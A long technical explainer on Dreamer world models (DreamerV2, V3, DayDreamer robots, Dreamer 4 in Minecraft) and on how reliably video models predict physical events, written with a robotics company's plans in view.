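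Two of the paper's findings bear on robots that learn from video. DreamerV2 scored lower on 51 of the 55 games when its world model stopped learning from images, but its scores changed little when its latent states stopped learning from rewards. The useful knowledge came mostly from predicting what things look like, and ordinary video can supply that without reward labels. But DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, probably because the ball is a single pixel and the decoder makes almost no error by leaving it out. A robot's world model could overlook a small screw for the same reason.

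DreamerV2 still needed different settings for Atari and for simulated bodies. The weights of the KL and entropy terms, for example, each differed by a factor of ten. Choosing such settings, called hyperparameters, takes many training runs. This is a more serious problem on a robot than in a simulator, because every run on a robot uses up hours of hardware time.

DreamerV3 removed this tuning. Hafner and Pasukonis's team used one set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari, 3D mazes and simulated robots. The main obstacle had been scale, since one task might pay rewards of 1 and another rewards of 1,000. Several changes made training stable across that range:

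- The network compresses large numbers with a function called symlog, which is sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1). It turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9.
- For rewards and returns, the network predicts probabilities over a fixed set of bins, so a huge reward doesn't cause a huge change to the network.
- Before training the actor, the program divides returns by their usual spread (from the 5th to the 95th percentile), but only if that spread is above 1. The entropy term then matters about equally in every task, and tiny rewards are not blown up into noise.
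- The encoder and the dynamics predictor mix 1% of uniform chance into their probabilities. No outcome ever has a probability of zero, which prevents sudden spikes in the KL.
- The 1-nat threshold, combined with the faster training of the dynamics predictor, allows the same KL weights for simple and complex images.

The researchers removed these techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. All of them helped on average, and those concerning the KL divergence helped most, though each made a difference only on some tasks. Larger models, from 12 million parameters up to 400 million, also scored higher and needed less experience to reach the same score.

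*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the 2023 preprint of the *Nature* paper, reports that DreamerV3 averaged 71% of human performance on the 3D mazes after 100 million steps, while an older agent, IMPALA, reached 66% after a billion. But on a set of exploration tests, DreamerV3 scored 0.01 out of 1, while a rival method scored 0.68. Dreamer learns to predict rewards from those it has already found, so imagined practice helps little if it has never found one.

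### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3 is best known for collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft. To get one, a player has to chop wood, make a series of tools, find and smelt iron, and dig deep underground, in a world that is new in every episode. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to do this from scratch, without recordings of human play or a curriculum of easier tasks. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and each took about nine days on one GPU. An earlier agent, VPT, had learned from human recordings and used 720 GPUs for nine days.

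Dreamer had some help. It received a reward for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. Dreamer discounts later rewards so that they fade over roughly 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play, so a reward for the diamond alone would have had almost no influence at the start of a 20-minute task. Dreamer could also craft items with single commands, and the researchers made blocks break faster. In the normal game, a player has to hold the mouse button down for hundreds of steps to break a block, and the chance that an untrained agent does this by accident is about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

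Success was also rare. By the end of training, the agents obtained a diamond in 0.4% of episodes, according to the preprint. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), a paper that replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, suggests that the old world model may not remember enough over long periods. Dreamer's ability to find diamonds at all is what matters for a research milestone, but a kitchen robot would need to succeed far more often.

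A robot could not collect that much experience anyway. At 20 actions a second, 100 million steps would take 58 days without a pause, and at 2 actions a second, 19 months.

### Four real robots

Wu and colleagues tested whether Dreamer could learn on physical robots within hours, without a simulator or demonstrations. They used DreamerV2 with the same hyperparameters on every robot. Their one practical change was to have one process control the robot while another trained the networks, so the robot didn't have to wait. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the result as an early real-world use of this kind of world model, with the same structure as in simulation.

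In the table, the number of actions is the training time multiplied by the rate at which the program sent commands. The methods in the last column are reinforcement learning algorithms without a world model.

| Robot and task | Training | Actions | Dreamer's result | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1, a four-legged robot: roll over, stand up, walk | 1 hour | 72,000 | Walks at the target speed | SAC learns only to roll over |
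| UR5, an industrial arm: move three balls between bins | 8 hours | 58,000 | 2.5 objects a minute | Rainbow and PPO drop the balls back in the same bin |
| XArm, a cheaper arm: move a soft object between bins | 10 hours | 18,000 | 3.1 objects a minute | Rainbow drops the object back in the same bin |
| Sphero Ollie, a wheeled robot: drive to a fixed goal | 2 hours | 14,000 | Average distance of 0.15, in units of the area's size | DrQv2 does about as well |

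The four-legged robot began on its back. It had no camera and relied on the angles of its 12 motors and the orientation and rotation of its body. After 5 minutes it could roll off its back, about 20 minutes later it could stand, and after roughly an hour it walked with a bouncing gait. The researchers had divided the reward into five parts, one each for an upright body, hip position, shoulder position, knee position and forward speed. Each part counted only when the robot had largely achieved the ones before it. These staged rewards guided the robot's learning, but the robot trained with SAC had the same rewards and still failed to stand. People also had to free that robot when its legs locked, whereas with Dreamer they stepped in only when the robot reached the edge of its training area.

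Next, the researchers repeatedly knocked the walking robot over with a large pole. Within 10 more minutes of training, it could withstand light pushes and quickly roll back onto its feet after hard ones. It did not recover as well at first, but it improved because the program kept adding the falls to its experience and retraining both the world model and the policy. The graph for this experiment shows a single run, so it is hard to say how reliably another robot would learn in the same time.

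The arms had a harder task because they had to find the objects in camera images and were rarely rewarded. The UR5 earned 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it in the same bin and earned 10 for dropping it in the other bin. It made little progress for two hours. Then it learned to find the balls, close the gripper near them and eventually push them out of corners. Rainbow and PPO learned only to pick balls up and let them go. Wu and colleagues suspect that those methods would need far more experience, but did not test this by training them longer.

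The study describes the arms as approaching or matching human performance. For the UR5, the human score came from three people who steered the arm with a joystick for 20 minutes, and anyone using their own hands would be much faster. The task was also simplified. The UR5 moved in fixed increments, could move up and down only while holding a ball, and opened its gripper automatically above the correct bin. On the XArm, a string tied the soft object to the gripper so that the object would get stuck less often. The robot sometimes used the string to pull the object out of a corner before grasping it. The string and the soft object would have been hard to simulate, but Dreamer didn't need a simulation of them.

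On the wheeled robot, Dreamer did about as well as DrQv2, which has no world model. The robot looks the same from the front and the back, so Dreamer had to work out its direction from a series of images, a task that suits the memory in its latent state. Learning a world model seems to help most when rewards are rare or a task has several stages, and less when every step earns a useful score, as it did here, where the score was based on distance to the goal.

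### Learning from one robot's own experience

DayDreamer shows that imagined practice can produce working behaviour on real robots quickly enough to be practical in a laboratory. But the conditions were much easier than those Embo has set itself. Each robot's world model started from scratch and learned about one body, one task and one place. The networks were small (DreamerV2's world model for Atari has 20 million parameters). No robot learned from the others or from video of people.

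The robots in DayDreamer recorded their own commands, so their training data included action labels. They also saw the same scene from the same camera that they would use later. A model that starts from cooking videos has to transfer what it learned to a different body and viewpoint, and DayDreamer does not test whether it can.

The researchers trained the XArm at night to keep the lighting constant. At sunrise, strong light fell across the bins and the arm's performance collapsed. It took about five hours of further training to recover, after which it did better than before. The arm adapted well, but its initial failure suggests that the models were narrow and generalized poorly. A household robot that needs five hours of training to handle a change in lighting does not work "out of the box".

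The robots could also correct their models continually. If the policy learned a movement that worked only in imagination, the robot soon tried it for real, and the failure went into the next round of training. Hafner told TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, that all the earlier Dreamers relied on this contact with the environment to "patch holes in the world model". He does not think this carries over easily to humanoids. The A1 could fall on its back hundreds of times and carry on, but a humanoid with a half-trained policy "will just fall and break itself", and it may damage its surroundings. Someone would also have to build many different scenes and reset them after every attempt. Wu and colleagues warn that many hours of learning wear out even the smaller robots.

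Hafner's solution was to learn from a fixed set of recordings and run the policy in the real environment only once it was good, as Dreamer 4 did in Minecraft. He told TalkRL that the earlier, small recurrent world model could not handle such varied video.

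## Dreamer 4: learning a long task from recorded video alone

Dreamer 4 is an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of people playing, without any practice in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described it in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (September 2025), when all three worked at Google DeepMind. Dreamer 4 is the closest published precedent for Embo's plan because its training stages come in much the same order. A large model learns to predict video, the researchers add a policy, and the policy then practises inside the model's predictions. However, all the video came from a single game, and the recordings included every key press.

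### From VideoGPT to Diffusion Forcing

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *VideoGPT*, built their video generator from two networks, which they trained one after the other. The first compresses a short clip into a grid of tokens. For clips of a robot arm pushing objects, it halved the height, the width and the number of frames:

16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 pixels → 8 × 32 × 32 = 8,192 tokens

Each token is one of 1,024 entries in a learned codebook. The second network, a transformer like those behind language models, predicts the tokens one at a time, each from the ones before it. A decoder then turns the tokens back into frames. Yan and colleagues also built a version that takes the robot's actions as input, though they judged it only by looking at its clips.

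At 8,192 predictions for 16 tiny frames, this method is far too slow for imagined practice. Most leading video generators now use diffusion instead. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program mixes a clean image, x₁, with random noise, x₀:

x = (1 − τ) × x₀ + τ × x₁

The signal level τ (tau) runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. The network receives a mixture of noise and image and estimates the clean image. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and takes 64 or more small steps, each towards the network's latest estimate.

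The steps have to be small because the early estimates are averages. Suppose a drawer is open in half the training images and shut in the rest. Nothing in pure noise indicates which to draw, so the best estimate is a blend of the two, and one big step would end at that blend. After a small step, the mixture looks slightly more like one of them. The next estimate is closer to that one, and the image gradually becomes an open drawer or a shut one.

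Older video diffusion models gave every frame in a clip the same amount of noise and generated the whole clip at once, so an agent couldn't react partway through. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) gave each frame its own noise level during training. The resulting model can keep past frames almost clean and denoise only the next frame, which starts as pure noise. A policy can then use that frame to choose an action before the model generates another.

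This training also helps with the errors that accumulate along a rollout. Chen and colleagues labelled the model's own past frames as slightly noisy, so the model relied on them a little less. The model's rollouts of Minecraft video stayed stable for 1,000 frames, far longer than the training clips, while two comparison methods soon broke down.

They also tried the method on a real robot arm, which had to swap an apple and an orange using a spare slot. The arm succeeded 80% of the time. A policy without memory failed, because the right move depends on where the fruits started. With visual distractions or a covered camera, the success rate fell only to 76%, compared with 48% for an ordinary next-frame model. But the arm learned by copying teleoperated demonstrations, without imagined practice.

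### The tokenizer and the dynamics model

Dreamer 4's world model has 2 billion parameters, five times as many as the largest DreamerV3. A tokenizer with 400 million parameters compresses each frame, and a dynamics model with 1.6 billion predicts the compressed frames. The researchers trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. Hafner told TalkRL that the team probably had more chips per person than any other in the company.

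Each Minecraft frame has 640 by 360 pixels, or 691,200 colour values. The tokenizer reduces these to 256 tokens of 32 numbers each, or 8,192 numbers, about 84 times fewer. Unlike VideoGPT's codebook entries, these numbers can take any value between −1 and 1. During training, the tokenizer learns to reconstruct whole images with up to 90% of their patches hidden. Hafner and colleagues found that this made the generated video more spatially consistent.

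Compression can still lose important details. In an early version, the model sometimes reconstructed a player's eight planks as seven, so the team had to enlarge the representation. Hafner told TalkRL that reconstruction is probably not the right objective in general, because a detail's size is a poor guide to its importance. For a practical problem, he would pay people to label the important details and train the model to predict those labels.

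The dynamics model is a transformer that takes a sequence of actions and compressed frames as input. Its context covers 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play at Minecraft's 20 frames a second. Those frames contain 49,152 tokens, too many to compare each one with all the others in every layer. In three out of every four layers, a token is therefore compared only with tokens from the same frame, and in the fourth, only with those at the same position in earlier frames.

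When a clip has no action labels, the program feeds the network a learned placeholder instead of an action. The same network can therefore learn from both labelled and unlabelled video. Embo would need this to combine internet video with its own robots' recordings.

### Shortcut forcing

A straightforward Diffusion Forcing transformer with 64 denoising steps generated only 0.8 frames a second on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Cutting the steps to four made it 11 times faster but ruined the video, because large steps produce blurry averages.

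Frans, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models*, had already dealt with this problem for still images. Their network receives the size of the step as an extra input. It learns the smallest steps in the usual way, and it learns each larger step by matching the result of two steps half as long:

s(x, τ, 2d) = [s(x, τ, d) + s(x′, τ + d, d)] ÷ 2

Here s is the direction in which the image should change, d is the length of the smaller step, and x′ is the image after the first of the two smaller steps. Say a pixel has the value 0.1 and d is 0.25. If the first direction is 0.8, the pixel moves to 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3. If the second is 1.2, it moves to 0.3 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.6. The network should therefore learn a direction of 1.0 for the double step, since 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 is also 0.6. Repeated doubling covers the whole path from noise to image. According to Frans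 and colleagues, this adds only about 16% to the compute needed for training.

Shortcut forcing combines this method with a separate noise level for each frame. Hafner and colleagues made two further changes to keep long videos stable. Their network predicts the clean frame instead of the direction from the noise to the frame. The direction depends on the exact pattern of the noise, which the network would have to carry through all its layers, and small mistakes in it would build up from frame to frame. The training also gives less weight to very noisy frames, from which the network can learn little beyond the average:

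weight = 0.9 × τ + 0.1

Each row of the table adds a change to the design in the row above. FVD (Fréchet Video Distance) measures how much the statistics of generated videos differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Design | Frames per second | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Forcing transformer, 64 denoising steps | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 steps instead of 64 | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
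| Predicting clean frames and measuring the error on them | 9.1 | 151 |
| Less weight on very noisy frames | 9.1 | 102 |
| Many short training clips and a few long ones | 9.1 | 80 |
| Attention across time only in every fourth layer | 18.9 | 70 |
| Further changes to attention | 28.9 | 91 |
| 256 tokens per frame instead of 64 | 21.4 | 57 |

Shortcut training recovered most of the quality lost by using fewer steps, but predicting clean frames and reweighting the noise raised quality well above that of the slow original. The researchers trained every version for 48 hours, so the designs that needed less compute benefited partly from completing more training in that time.

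The finished model generates 21 frames a second on one H100, slightly faster than the game runs, but Hafner told TalkRL that it is about 40 times slower than DreamerV3's recurrent model. A later revision of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the slower speed as a tradeoff for a model accurate enough to train policies without mixing in real experience.

### Playing inside the model

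To check whether the model responds correctly to actions, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it with a mouse and keyboard. The player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace, and completed 14. The player completed 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, and none in Lucid, another model.

After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often made the mistake of filling in large structures that nobody had built. The resulting video is plausible, because people in recordings who have placed a few blocks usually place more. But a policy that practised in such a model could learn that it only needs to place a few blocks to get a finished wall.

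In Dreamer 4's model, items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. The model also retains no information about anything that has been out of view for longer than its context. Hafner told TalkRL that if a player spends thirty seconds inside a house and walks out, the model generates a new landscape outside. A robot with the same memory could put a pan in a cupboard and have no record of its location ten seconds later.

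### Adding a policy and a reward model

After this pretraining, Hafner and colleagues insert "agent tokens" into the transformer. These tokens receive one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe. Small networks attached to their outputs predict the player's next actions and the reward for that task. At this stage the policy only copies human players, a method called behaviour cloning. The reward model learns from the dataset's log of game events, such as the moment a player crafts a pickaxe.

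Two design choices keep the world model from predicting success too often. First, the agent tokens can attend to the frame tokens, but not the reverse. Otherwise, the model could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to mine one, and predict a diamond whatever the agent did. Second, the policy imitates only clips in which a player accomplished one of the tasks, while training on video prediction continues with an unfiltered sample. A world model trained mostly on successes would be unlikely to predict failure. Likewise, clean robot demonstrations may be good for training a policy but poor for training a world model.

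### Practice in the frozen model

In the last phase, the transformer no longer changes. The program starts each rollout from a recorded moment and lets the policy and the world model continue it. The reward model scores the result, and a critic learns from the λ-return, as in earlier Dreamers. The policy's loss is new:

policy loss = 0.5 × (average log π for worse-than-expected actions) − 0.5 × (average log π for better-than-expected actions) + 0.3 × KL[π ‖ π₀]

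Here π is the probability the policy gives an action, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before practice began. An action counts as better than expected if its return is at or above the critic's estimate. A return 0.35 above the estimate has the same effect as one 0.01 above it, which prevents tasks with large rewards from dominating training. The KL term penalises the policy for moving far from the human-like behaviour it started with.

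The KL term is also the main protection against errors in the world model, because the policy never plays the real game during this practice. Hafner described one such error to TalkRL. In Minecraft, players make a pickaxe from two sticks and three blocks of a suitable material. When the agent tried other kinds of rock in imagination, the model produced a pickaxe, although the game does not allow it. No human player had tried this, so the recordings contained no failures for the model to learn from.

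In experiments left out of the paper, the team let the trained agent play the real game, added those recordings to the data, and retrained both the model and the policy. After a few rounds, the model was much harder for the policy to exploit, and the KL term could be much weaker. Learning from a fixed set of recordings was therefore a constraint the researchers chose for the paper, and performance improved when they relaxed it. Embo's fleet could collect such corrective data, provided the first policy is safe enough to run on a humanoid.

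### The diamond experiment

The recordings came from OpenAI, which had paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022, *Video PreTraining (VPT)*). Hafner and colleagues used 2,541 hours of this play, much of it unrelated to diamonds.

Dreamer 4 had to learn without interacting with the game. The trained agent then played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. It saw only the screen and used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, including dragging items around the crafting menus. Experienced players need 20 minutes to get a diamond, which is 24,000 actions at 20 actions a second.

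The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. "VPT" is the better of OpenAI's two agents that learned only by copying recordings. "Cloning" is a network trained from scratch by behaviour cloning. "VLA" is Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, fine-tuned to copy the same players. "World model + cloning" is Dreamer 4 before its imagined practice.

| Item | Dreamer 4 | World model + cloning | VLA | Cloning | VPT |
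|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
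| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 7 of 1,000 episodes (0.7%). With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Dreamer 4 is still probably better than the same agent without imagined practice, which found none. If the two were equally good, the chance that Dreamer 4 would find all seven diamonds would be about 1 in 128 (0.5⁷).

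The agent did far better at the earlier steps than at getting the diamond. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of episodes, taking 13 minutes on average. That left about 45 minutes for the search, but only about one in forty of those episodes ended with a diamond. Finding diamonds requires a long underground search, and the agent's 9.6-second memory may hurt it most there.

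The agent also had help with planning. During the test, it followed a fixed list of 25 instructions written by the researchers, such as "mine 10 logs" and "craft 20 planks", and moved on after completing each one. Without these instructions, the world model with cloning made a stone pickaxe in 38% of episodes instead of 89%. Hafner and colleagues list discovering such goals automatically as future work.

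### Pretraining and practice compared

Most of the improvement over plain behaviour cloning came from learning to predict video. For the stone pickaxe, starting from the world model raised the success rate from 54% to 89%, while imagined practice added less than one percentage point. For the iron pickaxe, the world model raised the rate from 0.6% to 16.9%, and practice raised it to 29%. Practice added more on the harder items, and only the agent that had practised found any diamonds. Practice also cut the average time to a stone pickaxe from 8.9 minutes to 6.7.

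For Embo, this suggests that pretraining on video could help even if imagined practice turns out to be unreliable on robots. The comparison with the VLA also supports this. Gemma 3 had been trained with far more data and computing than the world model, but predicting Minecraft video was better preparation for playing Minecraft. It is less clear that this would hold for a robot, because the world model had trained on the same environment in which the agent would later act, and no collection of internet video will match one customer's kitchen that closely.

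### How fair is the comparison with VPT?

Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 substantially outperforms VPT's offline agent with 100 times less data. The factor of 100 is correct for the video that OpenAI collected, about 270,000 hours, but Baker and colleagues filtered out unsuitable material and trained their policy on about 70,000 hours, 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

VPT also had no task instructions, so a fairer comparison is with the behaviour cloning agent without them, which made a wooden pickaxe in 34% of episodes, compared with 0% for VPT. That agent had no world model, so a good part of Dreamer 4's advantage comes from something simpler, such as using the contractors' real actions, whereas VPT's policy learned from actions that another model had guessed from web videos. Adding the world model raised the figure without instructions to 77%. Hafner's explanation to TalkRL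 is that predicting a few key presses extracts little information from a video, while predicting the next frame requires the network to represent objects and how they interact.

VPT did much better once it practised in the game. After about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes of reinforcement learning, it collected diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, according to Baker and colleagues, while human players with the same time limit managed 15%. VPT's rate was nearly 30 times Dreamer 4's, in episodes a sixth as long. But the training took roughly 200,000 hours of play, more than most robot companies could collect. Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can learn something useful without such practice, though it may perform much worse as a result.

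Even so, the researchers tested Dreamer 4 in the real game while developing it. Hafner told TalkRL that for about two months the team was close to getting a diamond and saw success rates rise every week. These tests did not train the agent, but they presumably helped the team decide which changes to keep. A robot company would have to run such tests on real robots. A single evaluation of 1,000 one-hour episodes would take 50 robots five days if each ran four hours a day, not counting the time to reset each scene.

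### Learning what actions do from a few labels

Embo's plan depends on learning mostly from video without action labels. Hafner and colleagues tested this by training the world model on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video while hiding most of the actions. They then gave the model the player's actions and measured how closely its predictions matched real recordings, using PSNR, which compares frames pixel by pixel, and SSIM, which compares their local structure. They scaled the scores so that a model trained without any actions gets 0% and one trained with all of them gets 100%.

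| Hours with action labels | Share of the video | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With labels for about 4% of the video, the model got most of the benefit of having labels for all of it. Baker and colleagues had earlier found something similar with a different method. They trained an inverse model to guess a player's actions from video, then trained agents on its guesses. Giving the inverse model more than about 100 hours of labelled play did not further improve the agents. They estimated that 100 hours of this data cost about $2,000.

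The other test covered parts of the game for which the training data included no actions. Most play takes place in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. Players can also visit the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End, which has yellow blocks and black towers. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three but supplied actions only for the Overworld. In the Nether and the End, the model achieved 76% of the benefit of full labels in PSNR and 80% in SSIM. The unlabelled video was necessary, since a model trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions when starting from a Nether scene.

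This is the paper's most encouraging result for Embo. A robot could learn from its own recordings what its commands do, and from other video what unfamiliar places look like. Hafner told TalkRL that there is "basically nothing standing in the way" of using very diverse web data, even if the data doesn't match the robot.

That goes beyond what the experiment tested. All the unlabelled video showed the same game, with the same first-person view, controls and physics. Only the scenery and objects changed. In cooking videos, the body and the viewpoint also change, which the Nether test didn't cover.

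The predictions in these tests also covered just 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds. That is long enough to show whether the camera turns the right way, but not whether a series of clicks at the crafting table produces a pickaxe. The diamond-finding agent used a world model trained with all the action labels, and the paper does not report results for a policy trained inside a model that had only 100 hours of labels. It also does not test whether more varied video requires more labelled hours.

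### The robot video

Dreamer 4 did not control a physical robot, but Hafner and colleagues trained a separate version of its world model on SOAR, a dataset with 180 hours of robot-arm video and the commands the arms received. SOAR contains both teleoperated demonstrations and attempts by a learned policy, so it includes failures, which a world model needs in its training data.

People then steered the imagined robot. In the examples, it picks up objects, flips over a bowl, presses a ball onto a plate, moves a towel and throws a bowl. The researchers describe the physics as accurate, but they report neither a success rate nor a comparison with real outcomes. They also did not train a policy in this model, so the paper demonstrates imagined practice only for Minecraft.

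They also trained a version on 100 hours of first-person video from 45 kitchens and had it continue unseen clips. The clips showed different tasks in the same kitchens, so this did not test it on unfamiliar kitchens. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, counts Dreamer 4 among digital results that "do not capture real-robot constraints". It adds that the model's accuracy and the data's coverage still limit imagined rollouts.

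Embo's founders know the design better than anyone, but others can now build on it. Hafner did not expect DeepMind to release the code, but Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a small team backed by the company Reactor published a full training pipeline for a reproduction. Another reproduction, *Dreamer-MC*, provides code for running a similar Minecraft model.

### Why robots may be harder than Minecraft

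Minecraft's rules are the same everywhere. Blocks have a standard size, a given tool always breaks a given block in the same time, and a recipe that works once will work again. In 2,541 hours of play, common interactions appear thousands of times in nearly identical form. Real drawers, by contrast, stick for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different movement.

Minecraft is unpredictable in another way. Hafner told TalkRL that an agent that turns around or enters a cave cannot know what terrain or creatures it will find, so a world model has to represent many possibilities. Diffusion models do this well, and this ability should carry over to robots. But most of the uncertainty in Minecraft is about what is there, while the effect of a key press is usually clear. For a robot, both are often uncertain, because the effect of a motor command also depends on things a camera may not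 show, such as the weight of a pan or the wear in a joint.

Rewards were also unusually easy to get. The game recorded exactly when a player mined a log or crafted a tool, so the researchers had reliable labels for all 20 tasks. Kitchens have no such record, so people or a trained model would have to judge every video.

Failure also does little harm in Minecraft, because the game starts again after the 71% of episodes in which Dreamer 4 makes no iron pickaxe.

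Data that covers more situations, including recordings of things going wrong, would address several of these difficulties. Hafner told TalkRL that the method needs good coverage and that robot developers will probably have to make a conscious effort to collect such data. He estimated that without it, imagined practice might improve a policy by 10% rather than 100%.

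## How well video models predict physical events

The main technical doubt about imagined practice is that a policy learns only as well as its world model predicts.

Researchers judge video models by three standards that are easy to confuse. The loosest is whether a video looks realistic. A stricter one is whether the events obey physical law, so that objects fall at the right speed and move only when something pushes them. The third is whether the model ranks robot policies in the same order as real trials do. A model can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a video of a swollen drawer sliding open at a touch may look realistic but be physically wrong. A model that makes every task too hard by the same amount underestimates success rates, but can still identify the best policy.

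*World-in-World* (2025) tested how much a video model's realism helps an agent carry out tasks. The agent proposed plans, simulated them in the model and revised them. Across four tasks, the paper found large gaps between a model's visual scores and the agent's success.

Imagined practice is more demanding than any of the three standards, because the predictions must also be right for movements the policy has not discovered yet.

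### How small errors grow

Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so it inherits that prediction's error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives a growth rate for this compounding error. In a simplified form, the error after H steps is at most:

ε × (Lᴴ − 1) ÷ (L − 1)

Here ε is the largest error that one step adds, and L is the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks in a step. If L is exactly 1, the errors add up to at most ε × H. Suppose the model misplaces the robot's fingertip by up to 1 mm per step. The values of L below are invented.

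| Situation | L | After 15 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer's rails guide the hand | 0.9 | 8 mm | 10 mm |
| The hand moves through free air | 1.0 | 15 mm | 50 mm |
| The fingertips are on the edge of the handle | 1.1 | 32 mm | 1,164 mm |

The last figure only means that the prediction became useless long before step 50. Contact tends to produce this kind of growth because a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the fingers hold or slip, and everything afterwards depends on which happens.

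The usual way to limit this error is to keep rollouts short. The early Dreamers imagined about 15 steps and let the critic estimate the rewards after that. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that consequences beyond the last step are not modelled. Short rollouts can also make training less effective. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer rollouts produced better policies within the range it tested, possibly because more of them lasted until the robot succeeded and earned the reward.

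Changing the network's design can also limit errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that errors exploded in 16 of 18 setups when the world models lacked layer normalization, a standard technique that keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale. Adding it prevented the explosions. How long a rollout can safely run therefore depends on the model, and developers have to measure it.

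### How practice finds the model's mistakes

Even errors that are right on average cause trouble once a policy starts choosing between predictions. Say a robot can try 100 different movements on the sticky drawer, and each really works 20% of the time. The model's estimates are correct on average, but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best-looking of 100 such estimates will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations too high:

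20% + 2.5 × 10% = 45%

The policy learns that movement. Its predicted success rate is 45%, but its real success rate is still 20%. With 1,000 movements to choose from, the highest estimate would be about 52%. More practice therefore raises the predicted success rate without improving the real one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation.

Real world models have a worse problem, because their errors often make failed attempts look successful. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, describes a robot that tried to lift a milk carton and failed. The world model generated a video of a clean grasp and lift, with no visible flaws. Most attempts in its training data had succeeded, so success was the more likely continuation. *WoVR* (2026) shows the same error with another grasp. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), three policies did better in both world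 models tested than on the real robot, though each policy had only five real attempts per task.

Errors are more dangerous when the model overestimates how well a movement will work, because the policy then learns to do something that fails. If the model underestimates it, the policy may not learn a useful movement.

One defence is to penalise uncertainty. Developers train several world models on the same data and subtract their disagreement from the imagined reward:

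penalised reward = average prediction − κ × standard deviation

The weight κ (kappa) sets how cautious the policy should be. In an invented example, five models predict that yanking the drawer upwards will succeed 95%, 90%, 30%, 20% and 15% of the time. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is 35 points, so with κ = 1 yanking scores 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. All five models predict a success rate close to 70% for wiggling the drawer, so wiggling keeps nearly all of its 0.70. A policy that practised only in the first model would have learned to yank, because that model predicts yanking will succeed 95% of the time.

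The evidence for this defence is mixed. In the study of long rollouts, a fixed uncertainty threshold reliably identified the regions with severe errors. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a related method to vision-language-action models. A separate network scores how far each imagined action has departed from reality, and training gives less weight to those that have departed further. The paper reports more stable training and better policies. But *Towards Safe World Models* cites work in which the uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance. If five models were all trained mostly on successful grasps, they may agree on a wrong prediction. Dreamer 4 used a cruder safeguard, a penalty for moving far from what human players did, which doesn't depend on such estimates.

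### Tests of physical law

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether a video model can learn a law of motion from video. They trained models from scratch on simulated videos of coloured balls that rolled, collided or fell. They gave each model the first three frames of a new video, had it generate the rest, and used a program to measure the balls' speed.

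For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest model in the main comparison had an error of 0.012 after training on 3 million videos. Measuring the real videos in the same way gives an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions were almost perfect. But when the ball's size or speed was outside the range in the training videos, the error was 0.427, or 36 times as large. Neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced this error. The models seemed to imitate the closest training example. For instance, after training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse for no reason.

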